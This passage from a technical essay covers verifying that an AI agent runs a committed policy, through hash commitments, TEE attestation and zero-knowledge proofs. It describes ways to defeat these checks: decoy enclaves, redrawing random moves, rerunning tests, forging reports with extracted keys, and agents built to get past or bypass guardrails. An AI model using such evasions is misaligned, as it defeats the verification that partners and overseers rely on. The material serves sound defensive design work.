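- h_AB = H(h_A ‖ h_B)
- h_CD = H(h_C ‖ h_D)
- root = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

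It publishes the root. To open layer C alone, it sends C, h_D and h_AB. The partner hashes C, combines the result with h_D to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of pieces adds one digest to the opening. To open any one of the 49,152 weights in the inner loop of the recurrent network that Weis and colleagues trained, a deployer would send the weight and 16 digests, which take up 512 bytes.

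*OVIG* (2026), a system for checking how a model was trained, hashes each piece together with its position number so that nobody can pass off one piece as another. If the other layers must stay secret, each piece also needs its own salt. Otherwise the partner could test guesses about layer D against the h_D in the opening, which would work if the layer were small.

Opening only part of a commitment could suit a hybrid agent like Lerer and Peysakhovich's, in which a hand-coded rule switches between a cooperative network and a defecting one. The deployer could open the rule and keep the networks private. The partner would then know when the agent switches, but would have to trust the deployer's claim that the network labelled "cooperative" cooperates.

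This hashing takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the algorithm. A graphics processor is much faster because it can hash a Merkle tree's pieces in parallel, and their system checked models up to 269 times as fast as their baseline. The system can also record a digest for each layer, which lets an auditor confirm that later training changed only certain layers.

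### Polynomial commitments

A polynomial commitment represents the weights as points on a curve. For example, the weights 2, 5 and 10 are the values of the polynomial x² + 1 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The deployer commits to the polynomial and can later prove its value at any x the partner picks, even one that doesn't correspond to a weight.

If the last weight changes from 10 to 12, the polynomial becomes 2x² − 3x + 3, which agrees with the old one only at x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 10, for example, the old polynomial gives 101 and the new one gives 173. With 49,152 weights, two different polynomials can agree at no more than 49,151 points, and practical schemes choose x from around 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, so a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal a change. Opening one random piece of a Merkle tree would have only a 1 in 49,152 chance of finding a single changed weight.

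Zero-knowledge proofs use this property to check a long calculation over all the weights at a few random points. In KZG, a common design, the commitment and each opening stay the same size however many weights there are. But the setup uses a secret number, and anyone who kept a copy could produce false openings.

### What the digest has to cover

The weights alone don't determine a policy. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes a model, which consists of its weights, architecture and training history, from an agent, which also has a system prompt (its standing instructions), a persona and access to tools. Someone can change the prompt, persona or tool access without changing the model.

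The commitment also has to fix how the machine reads the weights. Anchuri and colleagues commit only to the weights and assume that both sides already know the architecture. *TAO* (2025) also commits to the architecture, with one Merkle root for the weights and another for the network's operations and how they connect. Each weight entry covers the raw bytes, the number format, and the shape and memory layout of the array. Without the layout, a program could read the stored numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 as a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) or with rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), which give different outputs for the same input.

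Numerical precision can also matter. Suppose a policy cooperates if 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 is greater than zero. Standard 64-bit arithmetic gives a tiny positive number because of rounding, so the agent cooperates, but standard 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly zero, so it defects. Real policies are rarely this close to a tie, but a partner can't rule it out without knowing the precision.

Sampling temperature has a larger effect. Many networks produce a score for each move, and the program picks a move at random with probabilities that depend on the scores and the temperature T. If the score for cooperating exceeds the score for defecting by Δ, the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). Suppose Δ is 2 after a round of mutual cooperation. At T = 0, the agent always picks the higher-scoring move, so it never defects after such a round. At T = 1, it defects about 12% of the time. These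 are different policies, but the weights and their digest are the same in both cases.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a language model in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They recorded SHA-256 digests for six parts of a deployed agent: the model, system prompt, tools, document retrieval, supporting software and output-processing step. They did not hash the temperature, and raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs on 120 tasks while every digest still matched. They also did not hash the template that formats a conversation for the model, and adding an instruction to it changed 77.5% of outputs.

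Even when the temperature is fixed, a deployer that controls the random draws can run the correct policy at T = 1 and redraw until it gets the defection it wants, which takes about eight tries on average. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that pinning down a model's exact output would require measuring the model, the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. One remedy is for the deployer to commit to a secret random number before the partner sends one of its own, and for the agent to draw its moves using the two combined. Because the commitment is binding, the deployer cannot change its number after seeing the partner's. The commitment also hides the deployer's number, so the partner cannot choose its own to get the moves it wants.

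Researchers don't always keep these details, even for their own work. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) publishes SHA-256 digests of its experiment code, but its software did not set a temperature or sampling seed, and the researchers kept no record of the defaults that applied. The paper warns that the same behaviour is not guaranteed in future.

The commitment should also cover the policy's starting memory. Tit-for-tat stores its partner's last move, so if its memory starts as "defect", it opens by defecting. If its partner plays ordinary tit-for-tat, the two then take turns defecting forever instead of cooperating.

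How many layers of the system to check depends on what the deployer could plausibly change. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions before an agent runs. Its simulation leaves out the compiled program, the software package it runs in and the host machine, which a full check would also measure.

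### Different digests, same behaviour

A partner can also see a mismatch between digests when the policy's behavior hasn't changed. Anchuri and colleagues give the standard formula for the output of a unit in a neural network, a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i). The unit multiplies each incoming value a_i by a weight w_ij, adds the results and applies a fixed function φ. Apart from rounding, the order of addition doesn't matter, so swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The network that Harper and colleagues trained has five hidden units, so it can be written in 120 orders, each with its own digest. A network with 128 hidden units can be written in more than 10²¹⁵ orders.

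Su and colleagues likewise found that rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning, or installing a minor software update, changed a digest but none of the agent's decisions on the 120 tasks. They recommend treating a mismatch as a change to review. Sorting a network's units into a fixed order before hashing would prevent some mismatches, but no general procedure can tell whether two arbitrary programs behave alike.

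These mismatches are false alarms for the partner. An honest deployer can avoid most of them by publishing a new digest and letting the partner inspect the new version before changing anything.

### What a matching digest proves

If the digests match, the file the partner inspected is the file the deployer committed to, unless someone has broken the hash function. If the list of components is complete, the same holds for the whole policy.

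A matching digest doesn't prove that any agent runs that policy. Asking the deployer for the digest of the running policy doesn't help, since the deployer can resend the published one. Su and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who can forge the record of what is running. A trusted processor can instead report the digest of what it loads, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

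Even a genuine report that the committed model was loaded does not prove that the model produced a particular move. In Luck and colleagues' insurance example, the company attaches to each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's input.

### Two senses of "commitment"

A cryptographic commitment stops the deployer from later changing its account of which file it meant, whereas a commitment in game theory stops it from deviating from a policy or penalizes it for doing so. (Shiina and colleagues use the word in another sense, common in computing, for adding an entry permanently to a log.) A deployer that has published the digest of tit-for-tat has made a cryptographic commitment, but it can still defect without penalty.

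Confusing the two senses of "commitment" can lose the partner points. Suppose the partner moves first and thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the deployer will run the tit-for-tat policy it has shown. Honest and cheating deployers can both easily publish the correct digest, so seeing it should leave that estimate at 1 in 5. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 3, so the partner should defect and take 1 point. If it instead reasons that the deployer is "committed" to tit-for-tat, it will cooperate, expecting 3 points but getting 0.6 on average.

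A deployer can make a strategic commitment without cryptography, for example by handing its agent to a firm that both sides trust to run only tit-for-tat. But a digest can make such a commitment easier to enforce. If the deployer has posted a deposit that it loses for departing from its policy, the digest identifies that policy, and an arbiter with the file, the history and any random numbers used can work out what each move should have been.

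## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A digest identifies a file but doesn't show that the agent is running it. With trusted hardware, the processor records which program it loaded and signs that record with a key the deployer isn't supposed to be able to reach. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call the aim computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. They remark that it is not unusual for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another.

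### What a TEE isolates

The owner of an ordinary computer can read and change any program's memory while the program runs, because the owner controls the operating system and often also a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that no software can read and stops outside software from tampering with the contents.

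Trusted hardware products differ in how much software they protect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six of them. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application in an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A confidential virtual machine can run existing software unchanged, but the partner has to trust everything in it. Tit-for-tat is a few lines long, so a deployer could put it in an enclave with little else for the partner to inspect. An agent built on a language model usually needs a whole virtual machine.

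### Attestation step by step

Suppose the partner has inspected a policy and wants evidence that the deployer's machine is running it.

1. The deployer launches the program in the TEE. From then on, the processor keeps the rest of the machine's software out of the program's memory.

2. The processor measures the program. It hashes the initial code and configuration and keeps the result, called the measurement, in a register that other software can't overwrite.

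3. The partner sends a nonce, so that the deployer can't answer with a recording of an old report.

4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. Duddu and He write this as σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce), where the hardware protects the signing key.

5. The partner traces the signature to the manufacturer. A secret built into each chip certifies the key that signed the report, and the manufacturer's own certificate vouches for the chip. Without this chain, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the partner would know only that some key had signed the hash.

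6. The partner compares the measurement with the one it expects for the program and policy it inspected.

When a machine starts up in stages, it records each new component in the same register by hashing the register's old value joined to the component's digest. With the toy hash used earlier for the five-number policies, suppose the register holds 412 after the agent software has loaded. Adding tit-for-tat, whose digest was 163, gives 412 × 31 + 163, which leaves a remainder of 971 when divided by 997. Adding the version with one changed weight, whose digest was 758, gives 569 instead. The deployer can't load the changed version and then repair the register, because loading another file only adds to what is already recorded.

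The partner also needs to know that 971 is the right value. It can check this itself if the deployer publishes the source code and the same source always compiles to the same file. Otherwise it has to take the value from an auditor. Shiina and colleagues let users of their system choose between reviewing the code themselves and relying on a third party.

Even with these six steps, the deployer could keep a genuine TEE running tit-for-tat as a decoy, pass every attestation request to it, and play the game with another program. To prevent this, the program in the TEE can generate its own key pair and include a digest of the public key in the signed report. The partner then accepts only moves signed with the matching private key.

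The measured configuration also has to keep the deployer out of the machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that on servers managed with Kubernetes, a widely used administration tool, an administrator can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. They are concerned that a cloud company's staff could read a customer's data. A deployer that administers its own machine could use the same access to replace the policy after attestation, so the partner should check that the configuration forbids remote login.

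### Weights that arrive after launch

The measurement covers what the processor hashed at launch. A five-number policy can be part of the program file, but a language model's weights may take up many gigabytes, and the program often downloads them separately.

If a loader runs whatever file it finds at a given address, its measurement is the same whether the file contains a cooperative network or a defecting one, so the partner can't learn the policy from a genuine report. A loader can instead contain the expected digest of the weights, hash the file it fetches, and stop if the hash doesn't match. Because the digest is part of the measured program, changing it changes the measurement, so the report covers the weights indirectly.

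Shiina and colleagues use a checking loader in their system for language-model agents. The measured software image fixes the model version and the digests of its files. At startup, the loader checks the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) before letting the inference software load them. They note that anything written to disk lies outside the TEE's protection. A careful loader should therefore hash the copy already in protected memory, because the deployer could otherwise change the file on disk between the check and the load.

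An attested program can load any weights and report their digest, rather than refusing the wrong weights. The partner then compares this digest with the one it expects. This suits a deployer that changes models often, because the measured program can stay the same, but it doesn't protect a partner who checks the program's measurement and overlooks the digest.

### Graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. If only the main processor has a TEE, the deployer's software can still reach the weights and calculations on the GPU. NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode into its H100 and H200 GPUs.

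Schambach and colleagues describe how a program in the processor's TEE checks such a GPU. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from measurements of its own hardware and certifies it with an identity key embedded in the device. The program sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report. The program then verifies the certificates and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It also downloads reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver and compares them with the report. The processor and the GPU also establish a shared key to encrypt the data passing between them.

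The partner can examine the GPU's report itself or leave that to software it has already attested. Shiina and colleagues took the second approach in their system, where the inference software starts only after a verifier in the measured image has confirmed that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. This saves the partner some work, but the partner then has to inspect the verifier's code.

Gloria Z points out that the largest models do not fit in a single TEE. Every machine that holds part of such a model needs attesting, and so do the connections between them. Forough and colleagues warn more generally that protecting one component of an agent does not protect the memory, tools and channels around it, and they found no established framework that covers the whole agent.

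### An attested platform for agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) presents Omega, a system for running many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Omega gives the most privilege to a small monitor, less to the platform software and an orchestrator, and the least to the agents and the language model. An agent can contact tools or other agents only through the orchestrator, which checks each request against written rules, such as a limit on how often an agent may call a particular function.

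Attestation happens in two parts. At the start, the user sends a nonce, and the platform returns a report that also includes digests of the GPU's report and a fresh public key. The two sides use that key to set up an encrypted channel. When the user submits a task, Omega measures the input, the user's rules and the result, and combines these measurements with stored ones of the model and the other components, including adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour).

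The second part matters more for a reciprocity agent because it ties each output to the input and the model. The partner would get such a report with every move.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. Tamarin proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation works correctly, so it rules out flaws in the exchange of messages but not in the chips.

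The prototype also lacked the design's isolation between privilege levels, and the researchers ran their experiments without the measured startup. From a separate measurement, they estimate that the isolation would have added between 0.005% and 0.03% to the total time. The experiments don't show whether it would have withstood a hostile agent.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest much less. A developer may claim that their chatbot has a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's inputs, actions or answers. Users can't tell whether the claim is true, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent itself.

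One solution puts the guardrail in a public wrapper program. The trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper at launch, and the wrapper then loads the private agent as a secret input. When a user sends a message x and the guarded agent produces a response r, the wrapper requests a signed report containing the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r). The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper, and recomputes the hash. A valid report shows that the guardrail was running for that message, without revealing the agent.

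The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

A reciprocity rule could replace the guardrail. For example, a public wrapper could let the agent defect only if the partner defected in the previous round, and otherwise change "defect" to "cooperate". The deployer could keep the rest of the agent private, and the agent could even be untrustworthy, because the partner would need to inspect only the wrapper. The wrapper would still fail if it received false records of the partner's moves.

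Jin and colleagues warn that a valid report does not prove safety, because the guardrail makes mistakes. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the unmeasured agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only text prompts as the agent's private part, since a prompt can't execute anything by itself.

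How much of this applies to reciprocity depends on how easily a program can recognise a defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves, so a wrapper can enforce its rule without error. If defecting means supplying slightly worse data or holding back effort, the wrapper needs a classifier to judge the agent's work, and the classifier can make the same kinds of mistakes as Llama Guard.

The prototype also shows how narrow an attested boundary can be. Its agent and content filter used the internet to call language models run by outside services. The attested wrapper fixes which service it calls and can check that it has reached the right one, but the partner has to trust the service's operator to run the named model.

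### What attestation costs

These experiments used different hardware and workloads, so the results aren't directly comparable.

| System | Measurement | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | Output per second, H200 | 35.0% to 62.8% lower |
| Schambach and colleagues | Wait for first output, H200 | 11.2% to 38.3% longer |
| Bodea and colleagues | Output per second, H100 | less than 3% lower |
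| Bodea and colleagues | Wait for first output, H100 | 31.3 ms instead of 22.7 ms |
| Jin and colleagues | Time to generate a response, no GPU in the TEE | 24.8% to 38.0% longer |

Both GPU experiments used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the first, the loss generally shrank as the GPU worked on more requests together, from 1 up to 64. Schambach and colleagues explain that encrypting and copying data between the processor and the GPU causes most of the delay, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time when the GPU has more calculation to do. Bodea and colleagues sent only one request a second. A server with spare capacity can keep up with that rate even if it is slower, which may be why the output per second hardly changed while the wait for the first output grew by 38%.

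Attestation takes seconds or less. Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 to attest the model, 1.6 to attest the agent and about 0.2 to attest an input and output, and it can reuse most of these results. Jin and colleagues' system produced a report in about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Renting a machine large enough for the enclave cost them $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw.

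A simple reciprocity policy avoids nearly all of these overheads. The inner loop of the recurrent network that Weis and colleagues trained takes up about 200 kilobytes at four bytes per weight and needs no GPU. The overheads matter for agents whose policy is a language model, but even there they are modest compared with the loss when one betrayal cuts an agent's payoff from 3 points to 0.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than delay. Schambach and colleagues measured an attestation time of 1.16 seconds, but they skipped the H200 measurements that their verification software did not recognise. They also skipped a check of the processor's report, because their pre-production machine used a different root key from the one the software expected. A partner who insisted on every check would have rejected that machine, although nobody had tampered with it. By Bagwell's argument, a partner who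 gets used to such alarms has a reason to disregard them, so they stop working as a deterrent.

### Attesting a test result

So far the partner has needed to know the policy, or at least the wrapper, to interpret the report. If the weights are a trade secret, the deployer can attest a test result instead.

The deployer loads a public test program into a TEE and gives it the private weights. The program runs the policy on a set of histories, records how often it cooperates, and produces a signed report with this rate and the digest of the weights. When the agent later plays, another report shows that the machine has loaded weights with the same digest. Without seeing the policy, the partner learns, for example, that it cooperated in 98% of the tests in which its opponent had just cooperated.

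Jin and colleagues describe earlier research that produced attested records of a model's accuracy, fairness and safety in this way. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a related scheme for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but applicants want to know that it used the approved version. For each application, the agency would keep a signed record linking the digests of the original and processed documents, the measurement of the model and rules, and the output. Bicakci stresses that the scheme can't show that an evaluation was fair or correct.

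A test score has a similar limit, because it describes only the histories in the test. A policy that defects on 1% of histories has only a 5% chance of reciprocating in all of 300 randomly chosen ones, so a partner who sees a perfect score on such a test can be fairly confident that the policy's defection rate is below 1%. But a policy that defects on one history in a million has a 99% chance of passing a test of 10,000 histories. And if the test never includes a final round, a policy that cooperates until the end and then defects can get a perfect score.

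The deployer can also repeat the test. A policy with a 5% chance of a clean result takes about 20 attempts on average to get one, and the deployer can show the partner only that attempt. The partner could prevent this by supplying the random number that selects the histories, once for each set of weights. The deployer should commit to the weights before it learns that number, because otherwise it could train the policy to behave well on those histories.

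Small policies can be tested exhaustively. Su and colleagues' table covers sixteen histories, so a test program could check them all and report only that the policy never defects first. That would prove the property completely while keeping the rest of the table secret.

### When the deployer owns the machine

Most confidential computing is meant to keep a customer's data secret from the cloud company whose machine the customer rents. The company could lose many other customers if someone caught it spying. The usual assumptions reflect this. Bodea and colleagues consider an attacker who controls all the software on the host, but exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through a chip's timing or memory use. Duddu and He also exclude side channels, and trust the chip manufacturer. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't do anything that users could detect.

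A reciprocity partner is in a weaker position because the deployer gains directly from a false report and may own the machine, which would let it open the case, replace parts and take as long as it likes. To forge a report, the deployer only needs a key that lets it sign whatever it wants. It doesn't need to break into the agent's memory, since it can already read the same information in its own files.

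Researchers have extracted keys that remote attestation depends on. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from trusted execution environments (TEEs) on machines the attackers could physically access. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail obtained the complete key that Intel's TDX uses to certify attestation keys, and one of the physical attacks needed only low-cost equipment. The same paper presents a 2026 attack that used only software to extract the secret at the root of attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. After such an attack, a machine can prove that it is up to date and still be insecure.

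On TDX, an attestation key signs the report, and Intel's certification key certifies the attestation key. Anyone who holds the certification key can therefore certify a key of their own and use it to sign a report with any measurement and any nonce. The signature, the certificates and the digest of tit-for-tat would all look right to the partner. A deployer could even forge the report on a machine with no TEE, as long as they had taken the certification key from a genuine TDX machine.

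Manufacturers have only partly closed these gaps. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes AMD's protections against this class of memory attack as selective. *TEE Anchor* traces both 2025 attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory and concludes that a fix requires hardware changes. An update can't make those changes to processors already in use.

Schambach and colleagues say their design withstands attackers who can probe a machine's memory, but it relies on TDX for that protection, so the flaws undermine it too. Gloria Z, who wrote about TEEs as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the biggest problem with using them in AI governance is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. A partner can read the agent's source code but has no comparable way to confirm that a chip matches its published design.

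### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the deployer keep the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected, since the physical attacks require someone to install a device on the machine. Jin and colleagues used this arrangement in their experiment, renting the enclave from Amazon and trusting Amazon's software to measure the program and protect the keys. The partner must then trust the cloud company as well as the chip manufacturer, which is reasonable if the company has no share in the deployer's gains. This doesn't help if the deployer is itself a cloud company, and guarding the building doesn't stop an attack made entirely in software.

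The partner also needs to be able to verify that the deployer is renting the machine. An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the program but not their location, so a deployer could claim to use a data centre while signing reports at home with a stolen key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure the partner that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse TEEs in addition to the manufacturer. With either, a key taken from a second-hand machine would no longer be enough to convince the partner. However, the partner would have to trust the organisation that vouches for the machine, and that organisation would need to keep accurate records as machines move or leave service.

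The partner could instead demand reports from two manufacturers' processors, each running the policy, and accept a move only if both produce it. If a deployer had a 10% chance of being able to forge each report, and those chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of being able to forge both. They probably aren't independent, because the 2025 attacks exploited a feature that several manufacturers' products share, and TEE.fail affected both Intel's and AMD's. In the worst case, anyone who can forge one report can forge the other, and the second processor adds no protection. Different processors can also round numbers differently, so two unaltered copies of a large network may produce different moves.

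A manufacturer can revoke a key's certificate only after it learns that someone has extracted the key. Partners who check the revocation list will then reject later reports signed with that key. But the manufacturer will have trouble finding out, because a deployer has a strong incentive to keep quiet about a stolen key.

A partner can detect some cheating by comparing the agent's moves with its attested policy. Tit-for-tat, for example, never defects after its partner has cooperated. If the partner holds a signed report that the agent runs tit-for-tat, a signed record of its own cooperation and a signed defection in reply, then either the machine received a false history or someone has broken the attestation. The partner can show this evidence to anyone, so a forged key would allow only about one visible defection per partner. This doesn't work if the policy sometimes defects at random or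 the partner can't observe the defection. The deployer can also defect against many partners at once, before any of them has warned the others.

### What stakes a report can support

A report can still change what the partner should do even if some deployers can forge it. Suppose again that 1 deployer in 5 is honest, and that 1 in 10 of the dishonest ones can forge a report. A valid report then raises the probability that the deployer is honest from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, well above the 1/3 that a partner who moves first needs in order to cooperate. If half of the dishonest deployers could forge reports, the probability would be exactly 1/3. If more than half could, the partner should ignore the report and defect.

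How many deployers can forge depends on what they stand to gain. Cheating a trusting partner yields 2 points more than honesty. If a deployer gives up K points to obtain a forged key that works on N partners, it gains by forging when 2N is greater than K. With a 1,000-point key, it breaks even after 500 deals. If the payoff from betraying a cooperator is 21 instead of 5, the gain per partner is 18, and 56 deals are enough to come out ahead. Partners who consider only their own deal will therefore underestimate the danger, which depends on the total a deployer could gain with one key before the manufacturer revokes it.

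Revocation lowers that total. If each betrayal leads to revocation with probability r, a deployer that cheats one partner at a time can expect 1/r betrayals and a gain of 2/r. If r is 1/10, the gain is 20 points, so extracting a key isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. Cheating a thousand partners in the same round would still gain 2,000 points.

Given these sums, attestation is reasonable for many small or moderate dealings, especially when the deployer rents the machine from a company that gains nothing from the deception and the partner can confirm the machine's location. The sums don't justify relying on attestation alone when the deployer keeps the machine on its own premises and a single betrayal is worth more than the equipment and expertise needed to extract a key. An agreement between governments to restrict AI development, one of the uses Gloria Z considers, would be such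 a case, because each side could afford the attack and would hold its own chips.

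## Zero-knowledge proofs that a move came from the policy

A partner can use arithmetic to check a cryptographic proof that a move came from a policy, without having to trust any hardware. Attestation reports do require that trust, and a deployer that owns the machine may be able to extract the key behind them. However, producing the cryptographic proof takes far more computation than choosing the move.

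### The statement to prove

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof of inference as evidence that y = F(W, x, r). For a reciprocity agent, y is the move, W is the policy's weights, x is the history and r is a random seed. F is the public procedure that computes the move from these inputs. The deployer claims to know weights W that match the published commitment and produce this move from this history and seed. The proof takes the history as given, so it can be valid even if the history is false.

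The deployer has to prove that it holds a weights file that matches the commitment and defects on this history. Proving only that such a file exists would be worthless, because a SHA-256 digest has only 256 bits, so countless files share any given digest, and at least one of them almost certainly defects on this history. But nobody can find two files with the same digest, so the file the deployer holds must be the one it committed to.

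A proof system of this kind needs two properties, and a third if the weights are secret:

- Completeness: an honest deployer's proof always passes.
- Soundness: a deployer making a false claim has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Solberg calculates a chance of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, and Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, gives about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a similar system.
- Zero knowledge: the partner learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. To establish this, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that doesn't have the weights but produces transcripts nobody can tell apart from real proofs. If the partner could have made such a transcript alone, a real one can't have taught it anything about the weights. (The simulator can do this because it controls the random challenges, which a real deployer does not.)

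Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is short. Sable's proofs do not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Because of completeness, an honest deployer with a working machine never causes a false alarm, so Bagwell's problem doesn't arise. But a deployer could defect and send no proof. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand that a move without a proof is void or costs the deployer a deposit.

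Often the partner doesn't need a proof, because it has the policy and can recompute each deterministic move itself, which is trivial for tit-for-tat. Proofs are useful when the network is too big for the partner to run or when the deployer keeps the weights secret. Sun and colleagues expect many agents to have secret weights for privacy or commercial reasons.

### Turning a network into equations

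Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the deployer first has to round the network. Take a small policy with two inputs: how often the agent cooperated in the last five rounds, and how often the partner did. It has two units, one in favour of cooperating and one against. Multiplying the weights by 10 and rounding gives:

| | Weight on agent's count | Weight on partner's count |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in favour | 0.12 → 1 | 0.49 → 5 |
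| Unit against | 0.31 → 3 | −0.38 → −4 |

Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. The agent cooperates if the unit in favour then has the larger value. Suppose the agent cooperated three times and the partner four times. The unit in favour totals 1 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 23, and the unit against totals 3 × 3 − 4 × 4 = −7. After ReLU the values are 23 and 0, so the agent cooperates.

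Here the rounded network makes the same choice as the original on all 36 possible inputs. In larger networks, rounding can change the output. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32.5 billion parameters, picks the same top-scoring token (a word or part of a word) as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The partner should inspect and test the rounded policy because that is the one the proof covers.

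The deployer then writes each step of the calculation as an equation, or constraint, that the committed weights, the history and the intermediate results must satisfy. A single circuit for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would need more than a billion constraints, according to Wang. NanoZK instead proves each layer separately. The deployer commits to the numbers passed from one layer to the next, and the proofs for both layers must use those numbers.

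### Checking matrix products with sum-check

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. The sum-check protocol lets the partner check many of these multiplications at once.

In the small network, the deployer claims that the two totals are 23 and −7. The partner picks a random number, say 3, multiplies the first total by 1 − 3 = −2 and the second by 3, and adds the results to get a merged total of −2 × 23 + 3 × (−7) = −67. Merging the weights in the same way gives −2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 7 for the agent's count and −2 × 5 + 3 × (−4) = −22 for the partner's. The deployer now has to show that 7 × 3 − 22 × 4 = −67.

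It does this by drawing a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 7 − 29t equals 7 at t = 0 and −22 at t = 1, and the line 3 + t passes through the inputs 3 and 4. Multiplying them gives g(t) = 21 − 80t − 29t², which the deployer sends to the partner. The partner makes two checks:

1. g(0) + g(1) should equal the merged total, and 21 − 88 is indeed −67.
2. At another random point, say t = 2, g should equal the product of the two lines. The partner works out 3 + 2 = 5 itself, and the deployer opens its polynomial commitment to the weights to show that the other line equals −51. Since g(2) = −255 = −51 × 5, the check passes.

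If the deployer wants to defect and claims that the first total was 0, the merged total becomes −21. The deployer then needs a false polynomial that passes the first check, such as 44 − 80t − 29t². At t = 2 this equals −232 instead of −255, so the partner rejects it. A false quadratic can match the true one at two points at most, and Sable draws these challenges from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

For a network this small, sum-check takes longer than redoing the calculation. But multiplying by a 128 × 128 matrix takes 16,384 multiplications, and the partner can check them in seven such rounds, each halving the number of columns. The deployer can also get each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, which lets it produce the whole proof without waiting for the partner. In a zero-knowledge version, the deployer adds random masks to hide values such as −51, which reveal something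 about the weights.

### Lookup tables for everything else

ReLU isn't a simple sum or product, so the deployer uses a public table of permitted input-output pairs, including (23, 23) and (−7, 0). It proves that every pair it used appears in the table. Sable does this with the equation

Σ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ),

where α is a random number, the fᵢ are the pairs the deployer used, the tⱼ are the rows of the table, and mⱼ is how often it used row j. (The system first packs each pair into a single number.) A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right matches.

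The table's range must not include two numbers that the proof system treats as equal. Proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime p, so with p = 97, the numbers 23 and −74 are the same. A table running from −128 to 127 would contain both 23 → 23 and −74 → 0, so the deployer could use the second entry to turn 23 into 0 and defect with a valid proof. A table running from −48 to 48 prevents this and still covers every total the small network can produce. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves limits for every step so that two values can't be confused in this way.

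The counts mⱼ can also wrap around. If a deployer uses the same false pair p times, its fractions add up to zero and the equation still holds. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups, so the system checks them in groups small enough to rule this out.

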